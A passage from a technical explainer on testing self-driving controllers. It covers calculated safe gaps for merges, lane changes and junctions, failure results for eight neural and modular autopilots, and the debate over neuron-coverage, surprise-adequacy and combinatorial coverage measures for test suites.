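- In 0.38 seconds the arriving car covers 5 × 0.38 = 1.9 metres.
- The arriving car then needs B(5) = 2.3 metres to stop.
- The smallest gap that allows a safe merge is therefore about 2.3 + 1.9 = 4.2 metres.
- InterFuser reaches the merge point at about 5 metres per second, so the front vehicle must be at least 2.3 metres beyond it.

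The July version would give a gap of only 1.9 metres.

Li and colleagues ran tests at a gap of 4.2 metres and at smaller and larger gaps. With the front vehicle at least 40 metres away, InterFuser never merged safely at 4.2 metres. It waited in 45 of 65 runs and drove into the other car in 20. It crashed in nearly every run at 7.5 metres and merged safely in every run at 10. InterFuser therefore needed roughly twice the calculated gap to merge reliably, but it tried to merge at much smaller gaps.

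The collisions at 7.5 metres are the most informative. If InterFuser had accelerated fully, the arriving car would still have been 5.6 metres from the merge point when InterFuser got there, more than twice that car's braking distance. So InterFuser either merged more slowly than it could have or braked too late while driving the arriving car. The published verdicts do not show which, but InterFuser drove both cars, so it is responsible either way.

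The figure of 4.2 metres is approximate. The calculation treats the merge as a single point and leaves out the cars' length, which matters when the gap is about as long as a car, so a controller that waits at 4.2 metres is sensible. The researchers also use the calculated values as a guide to where to test, since they cannot measure braking and acceleration exactly.

The other three neural autopilots faced the same merge. Their calculated gaps differ because their top speeds and braking distances differ.

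| Autopilot | Top speed | Smallest safe gap (calculated) | Outcome with the front vehicle at least 40 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 4 m/s | 3.8 m | Usually waited up to 5 m, often crashed at 7.5 m, usually merged safely from 10 m |
| InterFuser | 5 m/s | 4.2 m | Usually waited at 5 m, crashed at 7.5 m, merged safely from 10 m with one exception |
| LMDrive | 6.5 m/s | 5.4 m | Usually waited up to 12.5 m and merged from 15 m, but left its lane in some runs |
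| MILE | 6.5 m/s | 6.7 m | Waited up to 6.7 m, crashed in every run at 7.5 m, merged safely at all larger gaps |

LMDrive was the only controller that never collided with the arriving car in these tests, because it waited until the gap was almost three times the calculated minimum. MILE behaved the same way in all five repetitions of every merge test, so its failure at 7.5 metres is easy to reproduce.

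### Lane changes and junctions

The researchers adapt the conditions to three other situations. In a lane change, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, so it needs s / v seconds to reach the other lane. The gap condition becomes

B(L) + L · s / v ≤ a

The tests use a lane change that takes 13.5 metres. At 4 metres per second, InterFuser needs a gap of 2.3 + 5 × 13.5 / 4, or about 19.2 metres. Most of its collisions occurred at 15 metres, where it did not have enough room and should have stayed in its lane. Its mistake at the 7.5-metre merge was different, because there it did have enough room.

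At a junction with a yield sign, the two vehicles leave in different directions, so the arriving vehicle's braking distance drops out. But the ego vehicle now has to clear the whole junction, which is c metres long, before the arriving vehicle gets there:

L · AT(v, s + c) ≤ a

In the neural tests, c is 20 metres. InterFuser starts 1.9 metres before the junction and needs about 4.4 seconds to get through, so the smallest safe gap is 21.9 metres. But it drove into the junction at much smaller gaps. In every run where it started at 4 metres per second, with the arriving car between 2.5 and 15 metres away and room to leave the junction, both cars were in the junction at the same time.

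At traffic lights, the time limit comes from the lights instead of an arriving vehicle. The light turns yellow just as the test starts, stays yellow for 3 seconds, and all lights are then red for 2 seconds. Going is safe if the ego vehicle enters the junction within 3 seconds and leaves it within 5:

AT(v, s) ≤ 3 and AT(v, s + c) ≤ 5

In both kinds of junction, the ego vehicle must also be able to stop behind a standing vehicle on the far side.

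### Tests on eight autopilots

For the neural autopilots, Li and colleagues used all four situations, with starting speeds of 0 and 4 metres per second, or only 4 in the lane change. They placed the arriving vehicle up to 40 metres away, and much further if the autopilot always waited at shorter distances. They placed the front vehicle up to 520 metres away. A program calculated the smallest safe distances and built a grid of test cases around them. It then added test cases wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going between two neighbouring distances. They ran every test case five times.

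In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues tested the four modular autopilots (Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) under rather different conditions. The ego vehicle started at up to 15 or 20 metres per second, depending on the situation, and the speed limit was 80 km/h. The researchers also turned off the random parts of the autopilots' behaviour so that repeating a test would give the same result.

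More importantly, the modular autopilots received the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator, while the neural autopilots had to work these out from camera images and lidar scans, or from camera images alone in MILE's case. The results are therefore not a fair comparison of neural and modular designs.

The modular autopilots have similar trouble deciding whether to go. In one merge test, Apollo started from a standstill and the arriving vehicle travelled at 80 km/h, which made the smallest safe gap 59.5 metres. Apollo waited when the gap was 85 metres. At 90 metres it pulled out and hit the arriving vehicle whenever the front vehicle was at least 100 metres away.

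Li and colleagues collect the results for all eight autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. The percentages below are the share of test cases in which the autopilot crashed or broke a safety rule around the switch from waiting to going. "Never went" means the autopilot waited even when the calculation allowed it to go, and "failed throughout" means the researchers recorded a safety failure whatever the distances.

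| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Junction with yield sign | Junction with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser (neural) | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE (neural) | 9.5% | never went | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser (neural) | 6.8% | never went | 71.5% | never went |
| LMDrive (neural) | 2.5% | never went | failed throughout | failed throughout |
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
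| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | never went | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| CARLA (modular) | 9.0% | 17.5%; never went from 2 of 4 starting speeds | 47.5% | never went from 2 of 4 starting speeds |
| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | failed throughout |

These percentages depend on the grid and are not accident rates. If the researchers had added more test cases with distant vehicles, every percentage would have fallen. InterFuser's 5.1% at merges includes the 7.5-metre gap, where it crashed almost every time. A low percentage can mean the dangerous range is narrow, but a car that enters that range is still likely to crash.

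### Why the yield-sign results are so bad

Transfuser has the highest failure rate in the table, 71.5% at yield signs, but few of these failures are collisions. It had no collisions when it started at 4 metres per second, and from a standstill it collided only when the arriving vehicle started right at the edge of the junction. In nearly all the other failures, two vehicles were in the 20-metre zone at the same time, which the rule forbids. The rule is reasonable, but two cars can break it and still miss each other by several metres.

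Transfuser never waited at the yield sign at any distance, so it is also misleading to describe its problem as a badly timed switch from waiting to going. A car that ignored the other road and drove through at 4 metres per second would break the rule at gaps up to about 22 metres and pass the test at larger ones. Transfuser's results are similar. It failed at gaps up to 25 metres and usually passed from 30 metres, so many of its passes are probably false acceptances. None of the other neural autopilots waited safely at the yield sign either, whereas three of the four modular ones sometimes did.

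The entries for autopilots that never changed lanes also need careful interpretation. MILE and LMDrive cannot change lanes. In extra tests, neither did so even on an empty road when its planned route required it. Transfuser can change lanes, but only if the stationary car in its own lane is at least 45 metres ahead. The test placed that car 1.9 metres ahead, so the result is little evidence of how Transfuser handles lane changes in more ordinary conditions.

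Transfuser's traffic-light result should not count as a failure when comparing autopilots, although the July table lists it as an overall failure. Even at its top speed of 4 metres per second, Transfuser would need about 5.5 seconds to cover the 21.9 metres to the far side of the junction, and the limit is 5 seconds. As the January paper explains, waiting, as Transfuser did, was the only safe response.

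### What LMDrive did at junctions

The July paper contradicts itself about LMDrive. Its table lists safety failures at yield signs and traffic lights, at every distance and from both starting speeds. The text reports safety failures at yield signs from only one starting speed, and describes unplanned changes of route at both kinds of junction. The text also says that all eight autopilots failed around the switch in at least two situations, but LMDrive has only one such entry in the table, for merges.

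The detailed results in the January paper help explain the difference. At yield signs, Li and colleagues observed a safe crossing in only four test cases across both starting speeds. In many of the others, LMDrive turned right instead of driving straight as planned, and sometimes ended up on the pavement. The other moving car, which LMDrive also drove, often did the same. In some test cases the two cars blocked each other in the middle of the junction.

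At traffic lights, the outcome depended on the starting speed. From a standstill, LMDrive failed to clear the junction in time in every test case except one, in which it got stuck behind the front vehicle. From 4 metres per second, it turned right in every run. These results support the July table's finding that LMDrive does badly at junctions, but the table combines wrong turns with dangerous driving. An engineer would need to treat the two separately, because a car that follows the wrong route may have no trouble judging gaps.

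### The cost of the method and its blind spots

Much of the work comes before the first test, when someone has to derive conditions for each situation and measure each controller's braking and acceleration. To test the neural autopilots, the researchers also had to change the CARLA test software so that several vehicles could use the same autopilot and start a test already moving. For the modular autopilots, they built maps of the four situations in four formats. This preparation lets the method concentrate simulations near the point where the autopilot has to change its decision. The method could save many more simulations if passing the hardest case guaranteed passing the easier ones, but several autopilots sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one.

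The four neural autopilots are older research models that other researchers published between 2022 and 2024. Their top speeds range from 4 to 6.5 metres per second (14 to 23 km/h), at which a car can stop within about 3 metres. The failure rates therefore may not apply to newer driving models or to normal city speeds. The calculation applies more widely, because a tester can repeat it for any controller after measuring its braking and acceleration.

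Focusing on the hardest cases can also hide very simple faults. InterFuser and MILE did fairly well in the traffic-light tests, which begin as the light turns yellow. When the researchers tested them with a light that was already red, both drove through it. They may have passed many of the yellow-light tests only because they ignore traffic lights. An ordinary drive through a city would expose this fault, and the long routes of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, did expose it.

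The method leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. It also assumes that other traffic obeys the law, so it excludes drivers who speed or run a red light. That assumption is useful for deciding who is at fault, but a real car also has to cope with such drivers.

Finally, the calculation uses distances and speeds, but not what the other vehicles look like. A white van in fog and a red car in sunshine are the same test case if they start at the same place and speed, even though they may be very different to a network that steers by camera images.

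## Coverage measured inside the neural network

A test plan based on distances and speeds does not cover how the network processes camera images. Some researchers therefore record the outputs of individual neurons during a test. They then look for tests that activate neurons earlier tests left inactive, much as a programmer looks for tests that run lines of code not yet executed.

### Neuron coverage

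Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017 as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the network version of statement coverage in ordinary software.

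An invented network with four neurons shows how quickly the measure can reach its maximum. The threshold is 0.5.

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Left bend | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Shadow across the road | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Pedestrian ahead | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 100% |

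The first three images achieve full coverage, although none of them contains a pedestrian. They produce only three of the 16 possible on/off combinations of the four neurons. The fourth image is the first to activate all four neurons together, and the network might respond to that combination by steering the wrong way. But coverage is already full, so a tester who relies on it has no reason to add the fourth image.

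In real networks, how quickly coverage rises depends on the network and the activation threshold. Pei and colleagues ran 10,000 images of handwritten digits through three networks and reached coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and notes that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%. The 2018 survey counts any positive output as activation, while *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, gives 0.5 and 0.75 as typical thresholds. Changing the threshold can therefore change the coverage figure a great deal, even if the tests stay the same.

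### Finer measures

One way to delay saturation is to ask for more than on and off. In 2018, the developers of a tool called DeepGauge recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divided this range into k equal sections. Their k-multisection coverage is

(sections hit by at least one input) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose the four neurons above all have a training range from 0 to 1, and k is 4. The first three images hit 12 of the 16 sections, so coverage is 75% instead of 100%. But the pedestrian image still doesn't raise coverage, because each of its four outputs falls in a section that an earlier image hit. The measure counts each neuron's sections separately, so the new combination of outputs doesn't count.

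Coverage also depends heavily on the number of tests. One image can hit at most one section per neuron, so 100 images can hit at most 100 sections per neuron. With 1,000 sections per neuron, a common setting, coverage cannot exceed 10%, whichever images the tester chooses.

DeepGauge also has measures for outputs outside the training range. Boundary coverage is

(neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

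Strong activation coverage counts only the neurons pushed above their range, as a share of all neurons. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

#### Criteria modelled on aviation software

For the most safety-critical aircraft software, testers use modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter criterion than statement coverage. For example, if a program brakes when the car ahead is both close and slower, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can change the decision on its own.

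In 2018 Youcheng Sun and colleagues (not the team behind LawBreaker) adapted this idea to networks. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Take a neuron a in one layer and a neuron b in the next. Under their sign-sign criterion, two inputs x₁ and x₂ cover this pair if

- a has a different sign for x₁ and x₂;
- every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign;
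- b has a different sign for x₁ and x₂.

Coverage is the share of these pairs that the tests cover. Under three related criteria, a large enough change in value can replace one or both sign changes.

The number of pairs grows quickly with layer size. Even the small cruise-control policy, with two layers of 64 units, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs between those layers, and each pair needs two suitable inputs. To find these inputs, Sun's team used the fact that many networks behave linearly as long as no neuron switches on or off. A standard solver for linear problems can therefore start from x₁ and calculate an x₂ with the required change. This is too slow for large networks, so they added an approximate search that follows the network's gradient, the direction in which a change to the input has the greatest effect.

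#### Distance from the training data

Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how unusual an input is for the network. For an input x, it uses the outputs of all the neurons in one chosen layer, called the activation trace a(x). The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the traces of the training data lie around a(x):

surprise = −log(estimated density at a(x))

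An input whose trace resembles many training examples has a low value, and an isolated one has a high value. The distance-based version is for networks that sort inputs into classes:

surprise = ‖a(x) − a(y)‖ / ‖a(y) − a(z)‖

Here y is the training example of the same class as x whose trace is closest to that of x, and z is the training example from any other class whose trace is closest to that of y. If x is 3 units from y, and y is 2 units from z, the surprise is 3 / 2 = 1.5. This version needs classes, so it does not work for a network that outputs a steering angle.

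Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and measures the share of sections that the tests have hit, so full coverage requires both ordinary and unusual inputs. The tester has to set an upper limit on surprise, because an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant. For example, a picture of an apple would have a high surprise value for a network that recognizes traffic signs, but a mistake on it would hardly matter.

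### DeepTest and the steering networks

Most test generators that use these measures work in a loop. They take an image from a pool, alter it, run the network on it, and check the output and the coverage. If the altered image raises coverage, they add it to the pool, where it can be altered again. They stop when time runs out or coverage reaches a target. Guo and colleagues explain that the method is based on the assumption that exercising more of the network makes hidden errors more likely to appear.

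Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied this loop to self-driving cars in a tool called DeepTest. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that turn camera images into a steering angle. The networks had finished second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity.

DeepTest can alter an image by changing its brightness or contrast, by shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring it, or by adding rain or fog. Its guided search applies two randomly chosen changes to an image. If the result activates neurons that earlier images did not, DeepTest keeps the image, alters it further, and soon tries the same two changes again. After a set number of failures, it moves to another image.

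Tian and colleagues started with 100 images and a threshold of 0.2. They compared the guided search with 7,000 images that each had a single change.

| Network | 100 original images | 7,000 altered images | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image-processing part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

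The guided search produced only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, so it reached higher coverage with a much smaller suite. But these figures exclude the images that the search tried and discarded. The guided images also combine several changes, so some of the gain may come from the combinations rather than the guidance. A random search over the same combinations would have separated the two effects.

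#### What counted as an error

Nobody had labelled the altered images with a correct steering angle. DeepTest assumes that fog or a slight blur should leave the right angle almost unchanged. It reports an error if

(labelled angle − network's angle)² > λ × (average squared error on the original images)

The labelled angle comes from the original image, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable. With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. The guided search found 820 (13%). Fog accounted for 4,448, of which 4,112 came from the Rambo network alone, and rain accounted for 741. The remaining 330 came from single changes, such as to brightness. The large total therefore mostly shows that Rambo does badly in artificial fog, which a tester can discover without measuring any neurons.

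The totals also depend on λ. For single changes, the number of errors falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10, under the same rule excluding changes that distort the image too much. For the guided search, it falls only from 1,148 to 597. When the researchers checked the errors at λ = 5 by hand, they judged 130 to be false alarms, 46 of them from the guided search.

DeepTest ran every test on recorded images, not in a closed loop, so it cannot show whether a wrong steering angle would have taken the car off the road.

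Tian and colleagues also checked whether neuron coverage changes with the steering angle, which would support using it as a sign of varied behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Although statistically significant, the two weak correlations are of little use for choosing tests.

Retraining Epoch on two thirds of the rain and fog images reduced its average squared error on the remaining images from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The researchers made these images simply by adding rain or fog, so the improvement is not evidence that coverage guidance helps.

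### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Researchers who proposed new coverage measures often supported them with similar experiments. They took a set of ordinary test images and added the same number of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Coverage rose, and they concluded that the measure responds to faults.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the larger number of images could explain the whole effect in this experiment. An object-recognition network reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on 5,000 photographs. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised the coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

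#### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues then compared only test sets of the same size. They used nine pairs of networks and datasets, including Chauffeur and another steering network, Dave. For each pair and each method of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). The share of adversarial examples varied at random from set to set. If coverage responds to faults, it should be higher in the sets with more adversarial examples.

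The researchers tested neuron coverage and four measures from DeepGauge, and found no consistent correlation of even moderate strength. The result was the same when they used the share of inputs that the network actually got wrong. Strong activation coverage did best of the five. The researchers left the aviation-style criteria out of the main study because they take too long to compute.

Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with a moderate or stronger positive correlation for more than half of the nine pairs. This is plausible, because adversarial examples often produce activations unlike those of the training data, and surprise measures that difference. But the correlation varied between networks, and users have to choose the layer and the limits of the range with little guidance.

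#### Coverage as a target

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) asked whether deliberately raising coverage produces better tests. They took established methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that the extra term made adversarial examples harder to produce.

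The 2020 study also examined how natural the images looked and whether the network's answers were spread across the possible classes. For the spread, it used

impartiality = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log C

where p(c) is the share of test images that the network assigns to class c, and C is the number of classes. The value is 1 if the answers are spread evenly. It is 0 if the network gives the same answer every time, as when a generator only ever produces pictures that the network reads as stop signs. Guo and colleagues summarise the study as a warning that raising neuron coverage may damage such properties of a test suite. In some cases, higher coverage even went with fewer detected faults.

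#### The 2022 replication

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a different experiment, by Yan and colleagues (2020), on images of digits, house numbers, everyday objects and land seen from satellites. They used DeepHunter, a generator that alters images in ways similar to DeepTest's. They took generated images that the network misclassified and that raised coverage, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network. Coverage rose at each stage, but no measure of network quality improved steadily.

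The replication then compared two kinds of misclassified images, those that raised coverage and those that did not. If coverage identifies more valuable tests, retraining on the first kind should give a better network. The researchers found no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.) These results give testers little reason to select misclassified images by coverage, although the comparison could have missed a small difference.

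DeepHunter also found fewer failures than two gradient-based methods for making adversarial examples (p < 0.001). These methods calculate which small change to each pixel would increase the network's error, so it is not surprising that they cause more errors than random rotations and blurs.

One result is more favourable to DeepHunter. Retraining a network on adversarial examples did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and significantly lowered the network's accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). The two approaches therefore seem to expose different weaknesses. Retraining still did not help when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, such as brightness and noise. This counts against Yan and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the difference comes from changes such as rotation, which gradient methods cannot make. The experiment did not include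 DeepHunter with coverage guidance switched off, so it is unclear whether the guidance contributes to the difference.

#### Are these fair tests of coverage?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug has low coverage, while a large suite that runs every line may trigger no bugs. A coverage measure can therefore be useful even if it does not rise with the share of adversarial examples in a test set. They also object that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, although developers also have to deal with programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings.

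This objection is a good reason not to rely on Chen and colleagues' correlations alone, but it has less force against Harel-Canada's experiment, which deliberately raised coverage and produced worse tests. Guo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Zenan Li and colleagues (2019), who found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and errors on unaltered images. Li and colleagues attributed earlier successes to the generators also searching directly for wrong answers.

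In two studies from 2024, one by Yan and colleagues and the other by Wang and colleagues, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of different classes in a test set, especially when there were few classes. Low coverage may therefore be a sign that a test suite is too uniform, but this is a much more limited use than deciding when to stop testing.

### Attempts to improve the measure

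Some researchers concluded that the early measures were too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a better one. For example, it should use a neuron's exact output instead of a threshold, take account of how neurons in a layer vary together, and need no settings from the user. Their own measure, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is large when their outputs vary a lot and do so together. For a layer with m neurons,

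NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × (sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs)

where each neuron also forms a pair with itself. Adding the values for all layers gives the result for the network. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than earlier measures both at ranking test sets and at guiding a generator.

Kim and colleagues, two of whom had helped invent surprise adequacy, found that adding tests can lower NLC, although it should never lower coverage. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the suite still includes the first two.

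Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5. If they come last, the program ignores them and the result is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest values for the same images differed by up to 10.42%.

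NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide that a test suite is complete. It is meant to combine all the layers, but the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total in every case that Kim and colleagues examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues ranked the test sets. For one ranking, Yuan and colleagues assumed that ordinary test images are better than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answer the same. Kim and colleagues planted 101 artificial faults by altering how a network was built or trained. The ordinary images detected 44 of them and the altered images detected 46, a small difference that shows the assumed ranking does not always hold. They have no such objection to the experiments that used NLC to guide a generator, so NLC may still be useful for that purpose.

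Other measures try to count only the parts of a network that matter. DeepImportance, for example, traces the network's decisions back to the neurons that contributed most and checks which combinations of their typical outputs the tests have produced. This addresses the problem in the four-neuron example, where the tests had covered every neuron but few combinations.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the practical value of structural coverage is in serious doubt, and call for measures tied directly to what a test is supposed to establish. They also say that the effect of coverage guidance on test generation is still poorly studied. Most of the evidence comes from small images. Of the 89 papers in their survey, 64 use a dataset of handwritten digits and 48 a dataset of small object photographs, while only 9 use Udacity's driving images. Computation is another obstacle for large driving models,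 because the program has to record huge numbers of neuron outputs, and most implementations recalculate coverage from scratch for every new input.

### Controllers that act over time

A controller makes a long series of decisions, and the measures above ignore their order. If it decides ten times a second, a 20-second simulation gives the network 200 inputs, so ordinary neuron coverage may come close to its maximum in a single run. Coverage is also harder to use for networks with memory. One part of Chauffeur combines information from 100 consecutive images, and applying a single change to images in DeepTest typically raised that part's neuron coverage by less than half a percent.

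Guo and colleagues describe a set of time-aware criteria in FalsifyAI, a 2023 tool for control systems with neural networks. Instant neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are active at least once within a given time window. Timed neuron coverage requires a neuron to stay active without interruption for a set duration. Suppose a neuron has these outputs over eight steps, with a threshold of 0.5:

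0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1

The second step is enough to cover the neuron under the instant criterion. If the timed criterion requires three consecutive steps, the fourth to sixth steps cover the neuron, but if it requires four, the neuron remains uncovered. The timed criterion can distinguish a brief reaction from a sustained one, and it takes longer to saturate. FalsifyAI has similar criteria for the most active neurons in a layer, and others for neurons whose outputs rise or fall.

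FalsifyAI uses coverage to help falsification, the search for a run with a negative robustness value. The search can get stuck at a test case where every small change makes the run safer, even though a very different test case would fail. FalsifyAI therefore runs two loops. The inner loop makes small changes to an input signal to lower the robustness value. If it finds no violation, the outer loop keeps the signals that raised coverage and uses them as new starting points.

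This design depends less on the link between coverage and faults. A run fails if it violates the formal requirement, and coverage only affects which tests the search tries next. If coverage turns out to be a poor guide, the tester wastes computing time but does not mistake a high coverage percentage for evidence of safety.

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Trujillo and colleagues (2020) count the neurons active at each step and cumulatively over many episodes (complete attempts at the task). Shi and colleagues (2024), who are not the Synthify team, instead measured which parts of the training data's range of states and actions the tests reached. They found that higher state coverage went with lower rewards, and used this to select varied sequences of states that were more likely to expose errors.

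The correlation could also arise because failures raise coverage. A policy that balances a pole well keeps it nearly upright and visits few states, whereas one that fails lets the pole swing through many angles.

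## Coverage measured over situations and behaviour

Coverage can also mean the range of road situations that the tests have produced and how the vehicle behaved in them. Measuring this requires no access to the neurons, and engineers can use the result to choose the next test. If they find that no test has combined fog with a cyclist, they know what to add, which they could not work out from learning that a particular neuron stayed inactive.

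Li and colleagues divide this kind of coverage into two parts. The static part is the road layout and the pattern of traffic on it. The dynamic part is where the vehicles start, how fast they go and how they move. Nobody can test every possibility in either part, so every measure groups similar situations and counts the groups.

### Combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing starts from the operational design domain. The tester lists the conditions that might matter and gives each a few values. For a merge, the list could include the weather, the time of day, the road surface, the number of pedestrians nearby, the ego vehicle's starting speed, the distance to the vehicle in front, and the arriving vehicle's type, colour, speed and distance.

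That makes ten parameters. With four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all once would take two years.

A covering array, which Tuncali and colleagues used for choices such as the car model, is much shorter. It only has to include every combination of values for any t parameters, where the tester chooses t. A small example with three parameters, two values each and t = 2 needs four tests:

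| Test | Weather | Arriving vehicle | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Car | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Truck | Night |
| 3 | Fog | Car | Night |
| 4 | Fog | Truck | Day |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so a controller that fails whenever it meets a truck in fog will fail test 4. But a controller that fails only with a truck in fog at night will pass all four tests, because none of them combines those three values.

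Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. A single test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The true minimum is between 19 and 24, according to the tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010), and a suite of 24 tests is known.

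| t | Combinations to include | Proven minimum number of tests | Smallest suite known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 19 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 76 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 304 | 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,216 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,864 | 11,197 |

The number of tests grows quickly with t but slowly with the number of parameters. Colbourn (2013) gives a suite of 26 tests that contains every pair of values for 15 four-valued parameters, which have more than a billion full combinations. A tester who is unsure whether a condition matters can therefore include it without needing many more tests.

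Random selection needs more tests to cover the same pairs. Each random test has a 1 in 16 chance of containing a given pair, so 24 random tests would contain about 79% of the 720 pairs on average. Reducing the expected number of missing pairs to one takes about 100 random tests.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

Testing small combinations of conditions makes sense if most failures depend on only a few at once. NIST, the US standards laboratory, reports on its web page *Autonomous Systems* that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, and it recommends testing combinations of five to seven. The early studies behind this finding looked at faults in conventional programs, such as a web browser and a web server.

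The pattern occurs in such programs because a bug is often reached through a few "if" statements, each of which checks one or two variables. Once those variables have the right values, the program reaches the bug whatever values the other variables have.

A neural network has no such statements, and it can fail because many small adverse effects add up. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian a detection score of 10 in good conditions and misses the pedestrian when the score falls below 4. If each of the ten parameters has one bad value that lowers the score by 1, a miss requires at least seven bad values at once. Only 3,676 of the 1,048,576 full combinations (0.35%) contain that many, so a suite of 24 tests would probably include none of them.

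Real networks may not behave like this invented one, and some failures do depend on a few conditions. NIST attributes one fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A suite built to cover pairs would still be unlikely to include this crash, because four parameters with four values each have 256 combinations and 24 tests can contain at most 24 of them. Increasing t would not help if the tester had not listed the brightness of the sky as a parameter.

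Two studies cited by NIST directly support combinatorial testing for driving software. In a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa, combinatorial tests with t = 3 found every type of fault, while random and search-based tests did not do so in every experiment. Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022) used planted faults in driver assistance systems and found that choosing tests by their combinations of conditions detected about as many faults with much less testing effort. Neither study establishes how many conditions must usually combine to make an end-to-end network fail.

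Testers can also apply the same count to existing tests. A NIST tool calculates what share of the t-way combinations a suite contains and lists the missing ones. For a large driving system, this can be more practical than building a covering array from scratch, especially if the suite includes recordings of real traffic.

### What the sensors see and where the car can go

A covering array describes a test before it starts. Other measures use data from the run, so they include situations that arise only because of what the ego vehicle does.

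Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023) developed PhysCov, which combines sensor readings of where the obstacles are with the region the vehicle can physically reach. PhysCov calculates this region from the vehicle's current speed and dynamics, and ignores whatever lies outside it. It then reduces the remaining shape to a simple geometric description, and coverage rises only when that description is new.

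The description can be pictured as the lengths of five lines drawn outwards from the front of the car, each ending where it meets an obstacle or the edge of the reachable region. If the tester rounds each length to one of four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible descriptions. With ten lines there are more than a million. Using more lines lets the tester distinguish more situations, but it takes more computation and makes high coverage harder to reach.

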